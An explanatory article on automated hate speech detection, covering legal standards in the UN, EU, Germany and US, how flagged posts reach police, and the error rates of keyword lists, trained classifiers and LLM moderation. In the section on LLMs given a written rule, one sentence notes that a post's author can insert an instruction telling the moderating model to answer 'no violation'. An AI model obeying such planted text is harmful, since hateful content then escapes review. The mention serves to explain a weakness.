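# Automated hate speech detection for monitoring online content and reporting it to the authorities

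## What counts as hate speech, and how does a post reach the police?

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find online posts that attack or demean people for a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Social media companies use it to decide what to take down, researchers use it to measure how much hate speech circulates, and public bodies use it to look for crimes. The software is usually a classifier, a program that gives each post a score or label for how likely it is to be hate speech. Some operators instead ask a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text model, whether a post is hate speech. Some of the posts these systems find go to police or prosecutors.

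Most hate speech is lawful, and countries differ on which hate speech is a crime. Researchers, platform moderators and prosecutors also apply different standards, so whether a post counts as hate speech depends on who is judging it. Software built for one of these standards will err in a predictable direction when someone uses it for another.

### Three standards

The everyday and academic definition of hate speech is the widest. *Hate speech im Internet*, a handout for a German criminology lecture, includes remarks that sound friendly but imply an insult, such as calling a man Greek but hard-working. Researchers who collect posts to train classifiers use differing definitions. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the resulting datasets for containing partly incompatible notions of what is hateful or merely offensive. A wide definition does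 little harm in the study of prejudice, since nobody has a post removed or faces a charge because of it.

Platform rules are a company's conditions of use, which the company can change. A user who breaks them can lose a post or an account. Facebook's first public rule covered "singling out" people by any of nine characteristics, a far lower bar than the international standard for incitement, according to the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023). A year later Facebook narrowed the rule to "attacks". Today *Hateful conduct*, the rule of Facebook's parent company Meta, covers direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, over characteristics that include race, religion, caste, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. It protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe attacks. An earlier version of Meta's rule gave nearly the same definition under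 the name "hate speech".

Criminal law is narrower still. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap by asking volunteer law students to check 488 posts from five public datasets of toxic and hateful language against eleven definitions. The definitions came from Canada's Criminal Code, four Canadian human rights codes and the rules of five platforms. The students found that 22 posts (4.5%) met at least one definition and marked another 28 as unclear. Of the 20 posts sampled from a dataset of implicit hate speech, nine were originally labelled hateful, but none met the enforceable definitions. One of those posts asked how anybody could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues class that as discrimination and interpret legal hate speech as requiring a direct insult, dehumanisation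 or humiliation.

These samples are small, and most of the posts were news-site comments that the team had picked for their toxicity, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary stream of posts. The German data show a similar result, though. Zufall and colleagues included 425 tweets that an earlier research project had classed as abuse or insult. Two laypeople using a legal manual judged fewer than 1% of them punishable under the EU's minimum rules.

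### Where criminal law draws the line

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted at a workshop of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is the best-known attempt to define when speech reaches that level. It treats criminal penalties as a last resort and separates speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative sanction, and lawful speech that still raises concerns about tolerance and civility.

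For the first class the plan has a six-part test. A court considers:

1. the social and political context at the time;
2. the speaker's standing with the audience;
3. intent, for which negligence or recklessness is not enough;
4. the content and form of the speech, including how direct and provocative it was;
5. its extent, meaning its reach, its frequency and whether the audience had the means to act;
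6. the likelihood of harm, meaning a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group.

The violence itself need not happen. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) specifies that a statement must meet all six parts, and UN guidance for field offices, which the Carter Center reproduces, sets the same requirement. A program can assess only the fourth part from the words alone. For the rest, it needs information about the author, the audience and the moment.

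*Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2008) sets the EU's minimum standard. It requires every member state to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Member states must also punish people who deny or grossly trivialise genocide and Nazi crimes in a way likely to incite such violence or hatred. Sexual orientation is not on the list, so an attack on gay people can break Meta's rules and still fall outside the EU minimum. Member states may go further than the minimum, or they may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting.

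Zufall and colleagues turned the decision into a series of yes-or-no questions. These ask whether the post addresses a group of people or someone as a member of one, whether the group is on the protected list, and whether the post incites hatred or violence. The decision doesn't define "inciting", so they used German case law, which requires that the author intend to influence others and go beyond rejection or contempt. For a post regretting that too few synagogues are burning, the answer to every question is yes. A post urging people to shoot left-wingers fails the second question because political opinion is not a protected ground, although in Germany a separate offence of publicly inciting crimes may well apply.

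Germany's main provision on hate speech is section 130 of the criminal code. In the translation on the government's statute site, Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, the first subsection applies to acts suited to disturbing the public peace. It covers inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, against "sections of the population", or against individuals because they belong to one of these. It also covers calling for violent or arbitrary measures against them, and violating their human dignity through insults or malicious slurs. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. The second subsection covers disseminating such content, which carries up to three years in prison or a fine, and its wording has no public-peace condition. Further subsections cover denying Nazi genocide and glorifying Nazi rule.

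The German offence is broader than the EU list because it covers "sections of the population". Zufall and colleagues note that this phrase includes refugees, whereas the EU list is too specific to cover "refugees" or "foreigners" as such. Germany added explicit protection for individuals later, when it had to bring section 130 into line with the framework decision, according to *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* by the anti-discrimination group BUG.

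German courts judge words in context. In the case *1 BvR 479/20*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, let stand the conviction of a former leader of the party Die Rechte, who had called the head of a Jewish community an impudent "Juden-Funktionär" (Jewish functionary) and urged a boycott of Jewish organisations online. The judgment depended on the effect of those words in context, given German history, so a list of banned terms would not have been enough to decide the case.

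Section 130 may soon change. A justice ministry draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2026), would raise the maximum sentence for dissemination to five years and let courts bar people from elected office after a six-month sentence. By October the government had put forward a bill that raised the threshold for the bar to a one-year sentence, according to Rath's *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, has proposed making denial of Israel's right to exist an offence under section 130, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). The ministry's draft changes the penalties under section 130 but not the definition of the offence. The Bundesrat's proposal would add a new kind of punishable statement, and a classifier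 trained on the current offence would need new examples to find it.

The United States, by contrast, has no offence of hate speech as such. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only where the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Klan leader had said that revenge "might have to be taken", which was too conditional to count as a direct call for revenge, according to Teaching American History's commentary on the case. American law separately punishes true threats.

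### One mild post under each standard

Suppose a man with a few hundred followers writes: "My new neighbour is Romanian, but he's surprisingly honest."

This is hate speech by the lecture's definition, because the compliment implies that Romanians are normally dishonest. Facebook's first rule arguably also covered it, since the post singles people out by national origin. Meta's current rule requires a direct attack, and the post praises the one person it mentions. Removal therefore seems unlikely, though two moderators could disagree.

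The criminal standards are easier to apply. Romanians are a protected group under the framework decision, but the post incites neither hatred nor violence. Section 130 doesn't apply for the same reason, and a snide implication falls well short of a malicious attack on human dignity. An American court would find that the post doesn't call for any action. Under the Rabat scheme, the post belongs to the third class, speech that is lawful but troubling.

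So a classifier trained on the wide definition should mark this post. But an official who then sends it to the police as a suspected crime is making a mistake that no improvement to the classifier would fix.

### From the post to the prosecutor

A worse post from the same man might call on readers to burn down the house where Romanian families live. Software scores the post as one item in a stream. If the score exceeds a set value, the system flags the post, or marks it as suspect, but the flag alone does not send anything to anyone outside.

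In most systems that feed the police, a person then reviews the flagged post. The reviewer may be a moderator at the platform, a media regulator or a member of staff at a reporting centre, a public or publicly supported office that collects suspect posts. When there are too many flagged posts to read, staff use the scores for triage and read the highest-scoring posts first. The reviewer should rule out the neighbour post at this stage. If the reviewer thinks the arson post is a crime, the organisation reports it by sending the text, usually with a link, a screenshot and the account name, to an authority. In Germany that authority is often the ZMI, the central office for criminal online content at the Federal Criminal Police Office.

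Someone with legal training then checks whether the post falls under a criminal offence. If it does, the post is called "criminally relevant", which is only a first legal opinion. Some reporting centres do this check themselves before reporting a post.

The authorities still need to find out who wrote the post. Sometimes the profile shows the person's name. Otherwise they ask the platform for registration data or an IP address, and ask the internet provider which customer was using that address at the time. If the provider no longer has the record, the police may be unable to identify a suspect. The framework decision requires a member state to have jurisdiction over online offences if the author was in its territory or the material is hosted on a system there.

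The police then investigate, and may question the post's author and, with a judge's order, search a home or seize a phone. German prosecutors have little freedom to ignore a punishable post. When Zufall and colleagues wanted prosecutors to judge sample posts for their research, they had to use 156 invented ones, because each real, punishable post would have obliged the prosecutors to open a case. Under the framework decision, investigations must not depend on a victim's complaint, at least in the most serious cases, so a report from a stranger, or one that began with automated detection, is enough.

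Finally, the prosecutor either brings a charge or closes the case, and only a court can find that the post was a crime. Hoven and Witting (2024), in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, found considerable practical problems in prosecuting antisemitic incitement under section 130 and proposed rewriting the section. The Rabat experts observed that, worldwide, real incitement went unpunished while states used vague incitement laws against minorities.

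Most automated detection is not used to report posts to the authorities. A research institute that counts hateful posts does not need to know who wrote them. If its software wrongly counts a post as hateful, the total is slightly too high, and the institute can estimate and correct the error by hand-checking a sample. If a platform makes the same mistake, the user loses a post and can appeal. If an authority receives the post as a suspected crime, the person who wrote it comes under suspicion and may learn of this only when the police write or call.

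### Counting the errors

These mistakes have standard names. Of 100 posts, for example, ten might meet the operator's chosen standard while a classifier flags twelve.

| | Meets the standard | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 (false positives) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false positive is a post that the system flags, or somebody reports, although it does not meet the standard. A false negative is a post that meets the standard but goes undetected. In a sample of 100 posts, 10 meet the standard, and the system flags 12 posts, 8 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of qualifying posts that the system finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all posts that qualify, here 10%. Real streams often have a much lower base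 rate, which lowers precision.

The operator sets the threshold, which is the score above which the system flags a post. Suppose a higher threshold leaves six flagged posts, five of them correctly flagged. Precision rises to 83%, but recall falls to 50% because the system now misses five of the ten hateful posts.

All of these figures depend on the standard used to judge the posts. Suppose the operator in the original example was looking for hate speech in the wide sense, and only one of the ten hateful posts is a crime. If that post was among the twelve flagged and the operator reports all twelve to the police, eleven of the reports are wrong. Precision has dropped from 67% to 8%, although the software has not changed.

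## How does software find hateful posts?

The earliest detection systems compared posts with lists of words. Later ones used classifiers trained on posts that people had labelled, and the newest give an LLM a written rule along with the post. The older methods remain in use because they are faster and cheaper. The post "My new neighbour is Romanian, but he's surprisingly honest" is a good test for all of them because none of its words is offensive.

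### Keyword lists

A keyword system needs only a list of words and phrases. It flags every post that contains one of them, so anyone can see afterwards why it flagged a post.

The program would not flag the neighbour post. An operator could add "Romanian" to the list, but the program would then also flag posts about Romanian football and elections.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) showed in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that words alone are a poor way to identify hate speech. They collected about 25,000 tweets, each containing at least one entry from the website Hatebase's list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful. At least three paid online workers judged each tweet. The majority judgment was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and merely offensive for about three quarters. Some of the rest were in the sample only because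 the list included words such as "bird" and "charlie", which people rarely use hatefully.

A shorter list of unambiguous slurs flags fewer innocent posts but misses more hateful ones. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of list to anyone who must use one. No list finds hate speech that contains none of its terms. The 2017 sample can't show how common such posts are, because every tweet in it contained a listed term.

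### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

A trained classifier uses numerical weights instead of the handwritten list. Developers collect posts and have people label them, and a training program adjusts the weights until the classifier's output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1.

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on their tweets is a simple example. It turned each tweet into a long row of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. Most of them recorded which words and short word sequences the tweet contained, with rarer ones counting for more. Others recorded its sentiment, its readability and its number of hashtags and links. The classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight w, added everything up along with a constant b, and converted the total into a probability:

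z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a tweet without any suspicious words has z = −3, which means its probability of being hate speech is about 5%. If a slur adds 4 to z, the probability rises to 73%. The classifier did this calculation separately for "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", and chose the label with the highest probability.

A classifier of this kind still depends heavily on individual words. The tweets with the highest hate scores tended to contain several slurs, and some of the tweets it wrongly marked as hateful were quoted rap lyrics. It missed a tweet saying that people who weren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive in the United States. It would almost certainly have marked the neighbour post as harmless, since that post contains a word of praise and no slurs.

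The next generation of classifiers used BERT, a language model from Google. Developers first train such a model on large amounts of ordinary text, so that its numerical representation of a word depends on the words around it. They then continue the training on labelled posts. The word "gay" can therefore count differently in an insult and in a film review. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of current methods, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) report that these classifiers are good at detecting explicit slurs but struggle with sarcasm and coded allusions. Such a classifier would flag the neighbour post only if its training data contained enough backhanded compliments labelled as hateful.

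Such examples are scarce. Researchers reused the 2017 tweets to train classifiers for *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of short test sentences. All 24,783 tweets had been found through keywords, and only 1,430 were hateful. Another option is to generate examples by machine. Kath and colleagues describe a dataset of 274,000 machine-written statements, in which most of the toxic ones contain no open insults. They report that classifiers trained on it became better at recognising implicit abuse.

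Many users also need more than a single yes-or-no label. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* that police and reporting centres want to know which group a post attacks, whether it incites violence and whether it might be a crime. A classifier can score a post separately on each of these, and one post can score highly on several.

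The most widely used trained classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw will keep offering it until 31 December 2026 but, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will not directly help users move to another tool.

Perspective's main score measures "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. This differs from hate speech, and the politely worded neighbour post hardly fits the definition. A separate score for attacks on identity comes closer to measuring hate speech. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. An operator with a fixed threshold could have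 seen flags drop sharply even though the posts stayed the same.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier is trained on posts that people, called annotators, have labelled. It is not given the written rule, so it can only infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The annotators' labels therefore determine what the classifier treats as hateful.

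Annotators usually receive a definition and a batch of posts, often without the surrounding conversation. Several people label each post, and the majority decides. Some projects hire online workers, while others use specialists. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared detection tools on German reader comments that professional newspaper moderators had helped label. The moderators' rule covered vulgar language and ordinary insults as well as racism, and the comment "Muslim terrorism. As always." was labelled "hate speech". The same comment might have a different label in another dataset. Bäumler and colleagues examined 28 English datasets and found that they differed in their definitions, labels and level of agreement between annotators.

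People can disagree even when they use the same definition. Some posts are ambiguous, and some readers are more sensitive than others. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which annotators with a strong tendency to put themselves down marked more messages as harmful. Annotators may also read too quickly. Davidson and colleagues suspected that their workers had skimmed a tweet calling for a boycott of the "racist" Redskins, a sports team, and labelled it hateful because of the name it was criticising. Those workers also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and the classifier reproduced the distinction.

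Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the German comments it was 0.61, which Weber and colleagues call substantial. If about a fifth of the comments are hateful, as in their test set, a kappa of 0.61 means two annotators agree on about 87% of comments. Most of this agreement is about harmless comments. Of the comments that at least one of the two calls hate speech, both do so for only about half.

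This limits what a classifier can learn. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call the neighbour post hate speech. The majority of three randomly chosen annotators would then label it "hate speech" about 65% of the time and "not hate speech" the other 35%. Across many posts like this one, the training labels would contradict each other, and nothing in the text would explain why. Even a classifier that always gave the likelier answer would disagree with the label on about a third of these posts, and more training data labelled in the same way would not help.

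Better annotators reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, three to a tweet, and agreement at the boundary of hate speech was still only moderate. Hartmann and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement instead of using the majority label, so that a score would reflect how many people object to a post. From a score of 0.6 for the neighbour post, an operator could see that readers are divided, which a majority label hides.

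### LLMs given a written rule

An LLM can classify posts without labelled examples. The operator combines an instruction, a rule and the post into one text, called the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model then computes a probability for each permitted answer, such as "violation" or "no violation", and the operator applies a threshold to the probability of a violation. Many operators instead use the model's written answer, sometimes with an explanation.

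This approach is called "policy-as-prompt". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes one version that contains only the rule and another that adds examples of posts that do and don't break it. Weber and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Their prompt stated the newspapers' rule in German, included up to four labelled comments and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

An LLM should flag the neighbour post under the wide academic definition and let it pass under Meta's current rule. The operator only has to edit the prompt to switch between the two standards, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels.

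The model may not apply the rule as written, because LLMs acquire their own tendencies about what to remove during training, and a prompt doesn't fully override them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, had two open models sort 500 tweets into "remove" and "allow" without any rule. They then gave the models a looser rule and counted how many removed tweets were now allowed, and a stricter rule and counted how many allowed tweets were now removed. Depending on the model and the rule, 27% to 52% of the decisions stayed the same. This probably overstates how often the models failed to apply the new rules, because the count included dehumanising tweets that even the looser rule would remove and harmless ones that even the stricter rule would allow. Both models are also far smaller than today's leading ones.

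Newer models have a related problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) inserted seven groups into each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck. All four LLMs they tested did very well overall, but two missed hateful sentences about women noticeably more often than the same sentences about other groups. In their explanations, the models often described the sentences about women as personal dislike of an individual. The workers who labelled tweets in 2017 had made a similar distinction. HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not eliminate the difference. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and with it in the prompt, one model stopped flagging many attacks on them.

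The wording of the prompt also matters. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. An operator who uses a company's model doesn't control the whole prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's own instructions take priority over the operator's. The post is also part of the prompt, so its author can try to insert an instruction, such as one to answer "no violation".

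LLMs are also slow and expensive for a large stream of posts. OpenAI runs small classifiers first and passes only the posts they pick out to a reasoning model. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model working directly from the rule. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested an intermediate kind of model, which accepts a written rule but returns only a choice or a probability. One of them, Jev, generally improved when the input also included the five most similar earlier decisions. Adding these decisions often just made the other, Laya, flag more or fewer posts.

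Deciding to report a post to the police has serious consequences. Kath and colleagues conclude that prompting a general-purpose LLM works well for trying out ideas and labelling data, but is not robust enough to automate decisions with such consequences.

### Why a ranking helps when labels fail

A score can be useful even when no threshold separates hateful posts from the rest. Tonneau and colleagues tested this on tweets representative of one day on Twitter in 2022, of which about 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but when they sorted the tweets by score, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%.

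In a stream of 100,000 tweets, this works out at roughly 290 hateful ones, with 145 of them among the 3,200 highest scores. If the system flagged those 3,200 as hateful, about 95% of its flags would be wrong, so the scores are nearly useless for deciding whether a particular tweet is hateful. But a person who reads those 3,200 will find hateful tweets roughly sixteen times as often as by reading at random, about one in 22 instead of one in 345. The other half of the hateful tweets have lower scores and may never be read.

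The scores' values are easy to misread, but ranking posts depends only on the scores' order. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean only about 4% in a stream where one post in a hundred is toxic. This difference would not change the order of the posts.

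An LLM that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no scores for ranking posts. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5.1 in this way, and it found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many that weren't hateful. A reviewer would have no reason to start with one flagged tweet rather than another. To rank posts with an LLM, an operator has to use the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

### What remains difficult

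The hardest posts to classify are those whose meaning depends on something other than their wording, such as posts in coded language. People replace a slur with an innocent word that insiders understand, or change its spelling to get past a filter. A classifier's training data contains no examples of a code that appeared last week, so some newer systems look up terms in a separate collection of known codes and add what they find to the prompt. Once someone notices a new expression, staff can add it to the collection without retraining the system.

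Recognising irony and insinuation requires background knowledge. A reader can tell whether "He's one of those people" is hateful only by knowing which people the author means and what the author thinks of them. Having an LLM write out its reasoning before labelling such posts improves results, according to Kath and colleagues. Research on the problem is still patchy. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 30% fully addressed implicit hate speech.

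People who condemn hate speech often repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) paired hateful statements with replies to them. In one pair, the first writer says that Jews are born greedy, and the second replies that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes". The reply contains the entire insult, and people online often leave out the quotation marks. Even GPT-4, the best model in that study, mistook a fifth of such quotations for the writer's own words, although prompts that explained the difference reduced the errors. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open models wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of HateCheck's sentences that quote hate speech to reject it. All of these models are now old, but Tonneau and colleagues found the same kind of mistake among the highest-scoring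 real tweets. The error is especially awkward in a system that reports posts to the police, because the suspect would be someone who had objected to the hate speech.

Reclaimed words are slurs that members of the targeted group use for themselves, often with pride. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, and the text may not show that. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) is an entry in a competition to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. It reports that training examples are scarce, that far fewer of them show reclaimed uses than other uses, and that the way people use these words varies between languages and cultures.

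More context would help with all of these. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without information about its author, its target or the conversation. If a long post quotes a hateful speech and condemns it at the end, the condemnation may be cut off. LLM prompts have room for more. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the account's name, self-description, country, follower count and recent posts. If whoever wrote the neighbour post had a history of posts about Romanian thieves, the insinuation would be much clearer. But the system then processes personal data about everyone it checks, including the great majority who have written nothing hateful.

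Software that reads only text can also miss hate that depends on an image. A caption such as "Look who's moved in" is harmless until it appears over a picture of rats outside a refugee hostel. Mazzoni and Failla had a separate model write neutral descriptions of the images in posts from the social network Bluesky, and gave the detection models these descriptions together with the text. But a neutral description may leave out the allusion that makes a picture hateful. Newer models such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision process the image and the text together. Transcripts of speech lose the speaker's tone, which can turn a polite sentence into an insult. Kath and colleagues describe a small test on short recorded conversations in which a system that used the sound of the voice as well as the words was right 92% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for systems that used only the text. A video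 can contain speech, pictures and on-screen text that are harmless separately but hateful together.

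## How often is the software wrong?

A detection system's error rate depends heavily on which posts it is tested on. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the same publicly available models on three kinds of text. The models scored 87.2% on average on HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences; 40% on the labelled datasets that researchers usually use; and 9.4% on a random sample of tweets from a single day.

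The measure here is average precision. The posts are sorted from highest to lowest score, and for each hateful post, the share of hateful posts from the top of the list down to that post is calculated. Average precision is the average of those shares. A perfect ranking gives 100%, while a random order gives roughly the share of hateful posts in the whole sample, which was 0.7% here. A score of 9.4% is therefore much better than chance, but anyone reading down such a list would mostly be reading posts that aren't hateful.

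### One day on Twitter

The larger audit, by Tonneau and colleagues, drew its 540,000 tweets from a collection of all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours on 21 September 2022. Researchers had saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted. The audit covers eight languages and, separately, four countries where most tweets are in English. For each of these twelve groups, the team took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a preference for those that already had likes or replies. Annotators used Twitter's own rule at the time to sort the tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. "Offensive" meant abuse or swearing that did not target a protected group. The first author rechecked every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful.

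Counting each of the eight languages equally, an average of 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and 0.025% were violent hate speech, meaning calls for physical harm or direct threats against a group. Weighted by the number of tweets, the hateful share falls to 0.23%, because English is by far the largest of the eight languages and has relatively little hate speech. That is about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, 11,000 of them violent. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day in the order they appear would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

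The base rate also changes with the definition. *HateDay* used tweets from the same day but included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". By that standard, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and about two thirds of those attacked political groups. Under Twitter's rule, 0.25% of German tweets were hateful.

Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still online, and about 80% of the hateful ones were. Twitter removed only some of the 20.4% that had disappeared, since some users will have deleted their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, explain 8.6 of those 20.4 percentage points. In a comparison that adjusted for differences between tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral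 ones. The result was similar for violent hate speech, with 12 of 60 tweets gone, but the audit could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in so small a sample.

These removal figures don't show how often Twitter's software was wrong. A hateful tweet may have stayed up because no classifier flagged it, no moderator read it, or a moderator decided to leave it. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, partway through the five months, although Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the team in place before the change.

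### Why most flags are wrong when hate speech is rare

With a base rate this low, most of the posts that even a good classifier flags will not meet the standard. Suppose it finds 80% of the posts that meet the standard and wrongly flags 1% of those that do not (its false positive rate). The table applies these assumed values to a million posts, using the audit's two base rates.

| | All hate speech | Violent hate speech only |
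|---|---|---|
| Posts that meet the standard | 2,900 | 250 |
| Flagged rightly (80%) | 2,320 | 200 |
| Posts that do not meet it | 997,100 | 999,750 |
| Flagged wrongly (1%) | 9,971 | 9,998 |
| Precision | 19% | 2% |

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. A supplier could truthfully advertise that this classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, even if four out of five flags a customer received were wrong.

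Better recall would hardly help. If the classifier found all 2,900 hateful posts, precision would rise only from 19% to 23%. The false positive rate matters much more. To reach 90% precision, the classifier could make no more than 258 wrong flags alongside its 2,320 correct ones, or about 1 for every 3,900 of the 997,100 posts that are not hateful. For violent hate speech, the limit is 22 wrong flags, or 1 in 45,000. A classifier built only to find open threats might well have a false positive rate below 1%, but the rate would have to be 450 times lower than 1% to meet that limit.

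The same classifier looks excellent on a typical test set. In the German newspaper comments that Weber and colleagues used, 20.7% were hate speech. With the same recall and false positive rate, the classifier's precision on those comments would be 95%. The newspapers' moderators were willing to accept false positives because a person reads every comment anyway.

Test sets of the usual size are too small to show whether a classifier is good enough. HateCheck has 3,728 sentences in all, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 harmless post in 3,900 would probably make no such mistake on it, and one several times worse might also make none. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, the first classifier would wrongly flag about eight, and annotators would probably disagree about some of those.

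The assumed classifier is also better than the public ones that researchers have tested on real streams of posts. It would flag 1.2% of all posts to catch 80% of the hate speech, while the best models that Tonneau and colleagues tested in *HateDay* had to flag at least 10% of all tweets to catch that much. At the study's average base rate of 0.7%, flagging 10% of tweets would give a precision of about 6%. Flagging only the 1% of tweets that the models scored highest caught between 20% and 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries, which implies a precision of very roughly 14% to 28%.

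Low precision is also a problem for anyone counting hate speech. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that Zephyr, an older open LLM, flagged exactly the right number of tweets in a collection where 43.0% were hateful. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but the two errors cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a real stream. If 0.29% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 24% of posts.

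### What the models flagged and what they missed

For each language, the 2026 audit tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Perspective gave the best ranking in all eight languages, but even with its score, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. *HateDay* tested models available in August 2024 and found no language or country where precision and recall were both above 50%.

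GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. The prompt may partly explain the low precision. It described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators' rule required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. A model that followed the prompt would flag the post about the surprisingly honest Romanian neighbour, and the audit would count this as a false positive. With a narrower prompt, the model might have produced fewer false positives, but it would probably also have missed more hate speech.

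GPT-5.1 appears to be the newest model with published results on a representative stream of posts. Developers have since released stronger models, but the evidence on those comes from constructed sentences. On 24 and 25 September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, a set of such sentences. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless sentences not flagged.

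If such a model caught 96% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, its precision on the audit's tweets would be below 7%. The false positive rate in a real stream could be much lower, because HateCheck's harmless sentences are deliberately difficult and most ordinary posts are nothing like hate speech. But a high score on HateCheck is weak evidence of a low rate on real posts. Perspective's average precision was 95.1% on HateCheck's English sentences and 10.1% on the English tweets in *HateDay*. Part of that drop comes from the difference in base rates, since most of HateCheck's sentences are hateful.

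Most of what is known about the errors comes from the older classifiers. In the 2026 audit, offensive tweets were the largest group of false positives and made up 38% of the tweets with the highest scores (the top 0.5%). Offensive tweets share vocabulary with hate speech and are far more common. In *HateDay*, they outnumbered hateful tweets by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Other false positives quoted hate speech or looked like replies whose meaning depended on the tweet above. A few were close in spelling to something hateful, such as "emigration is a catastrophy".

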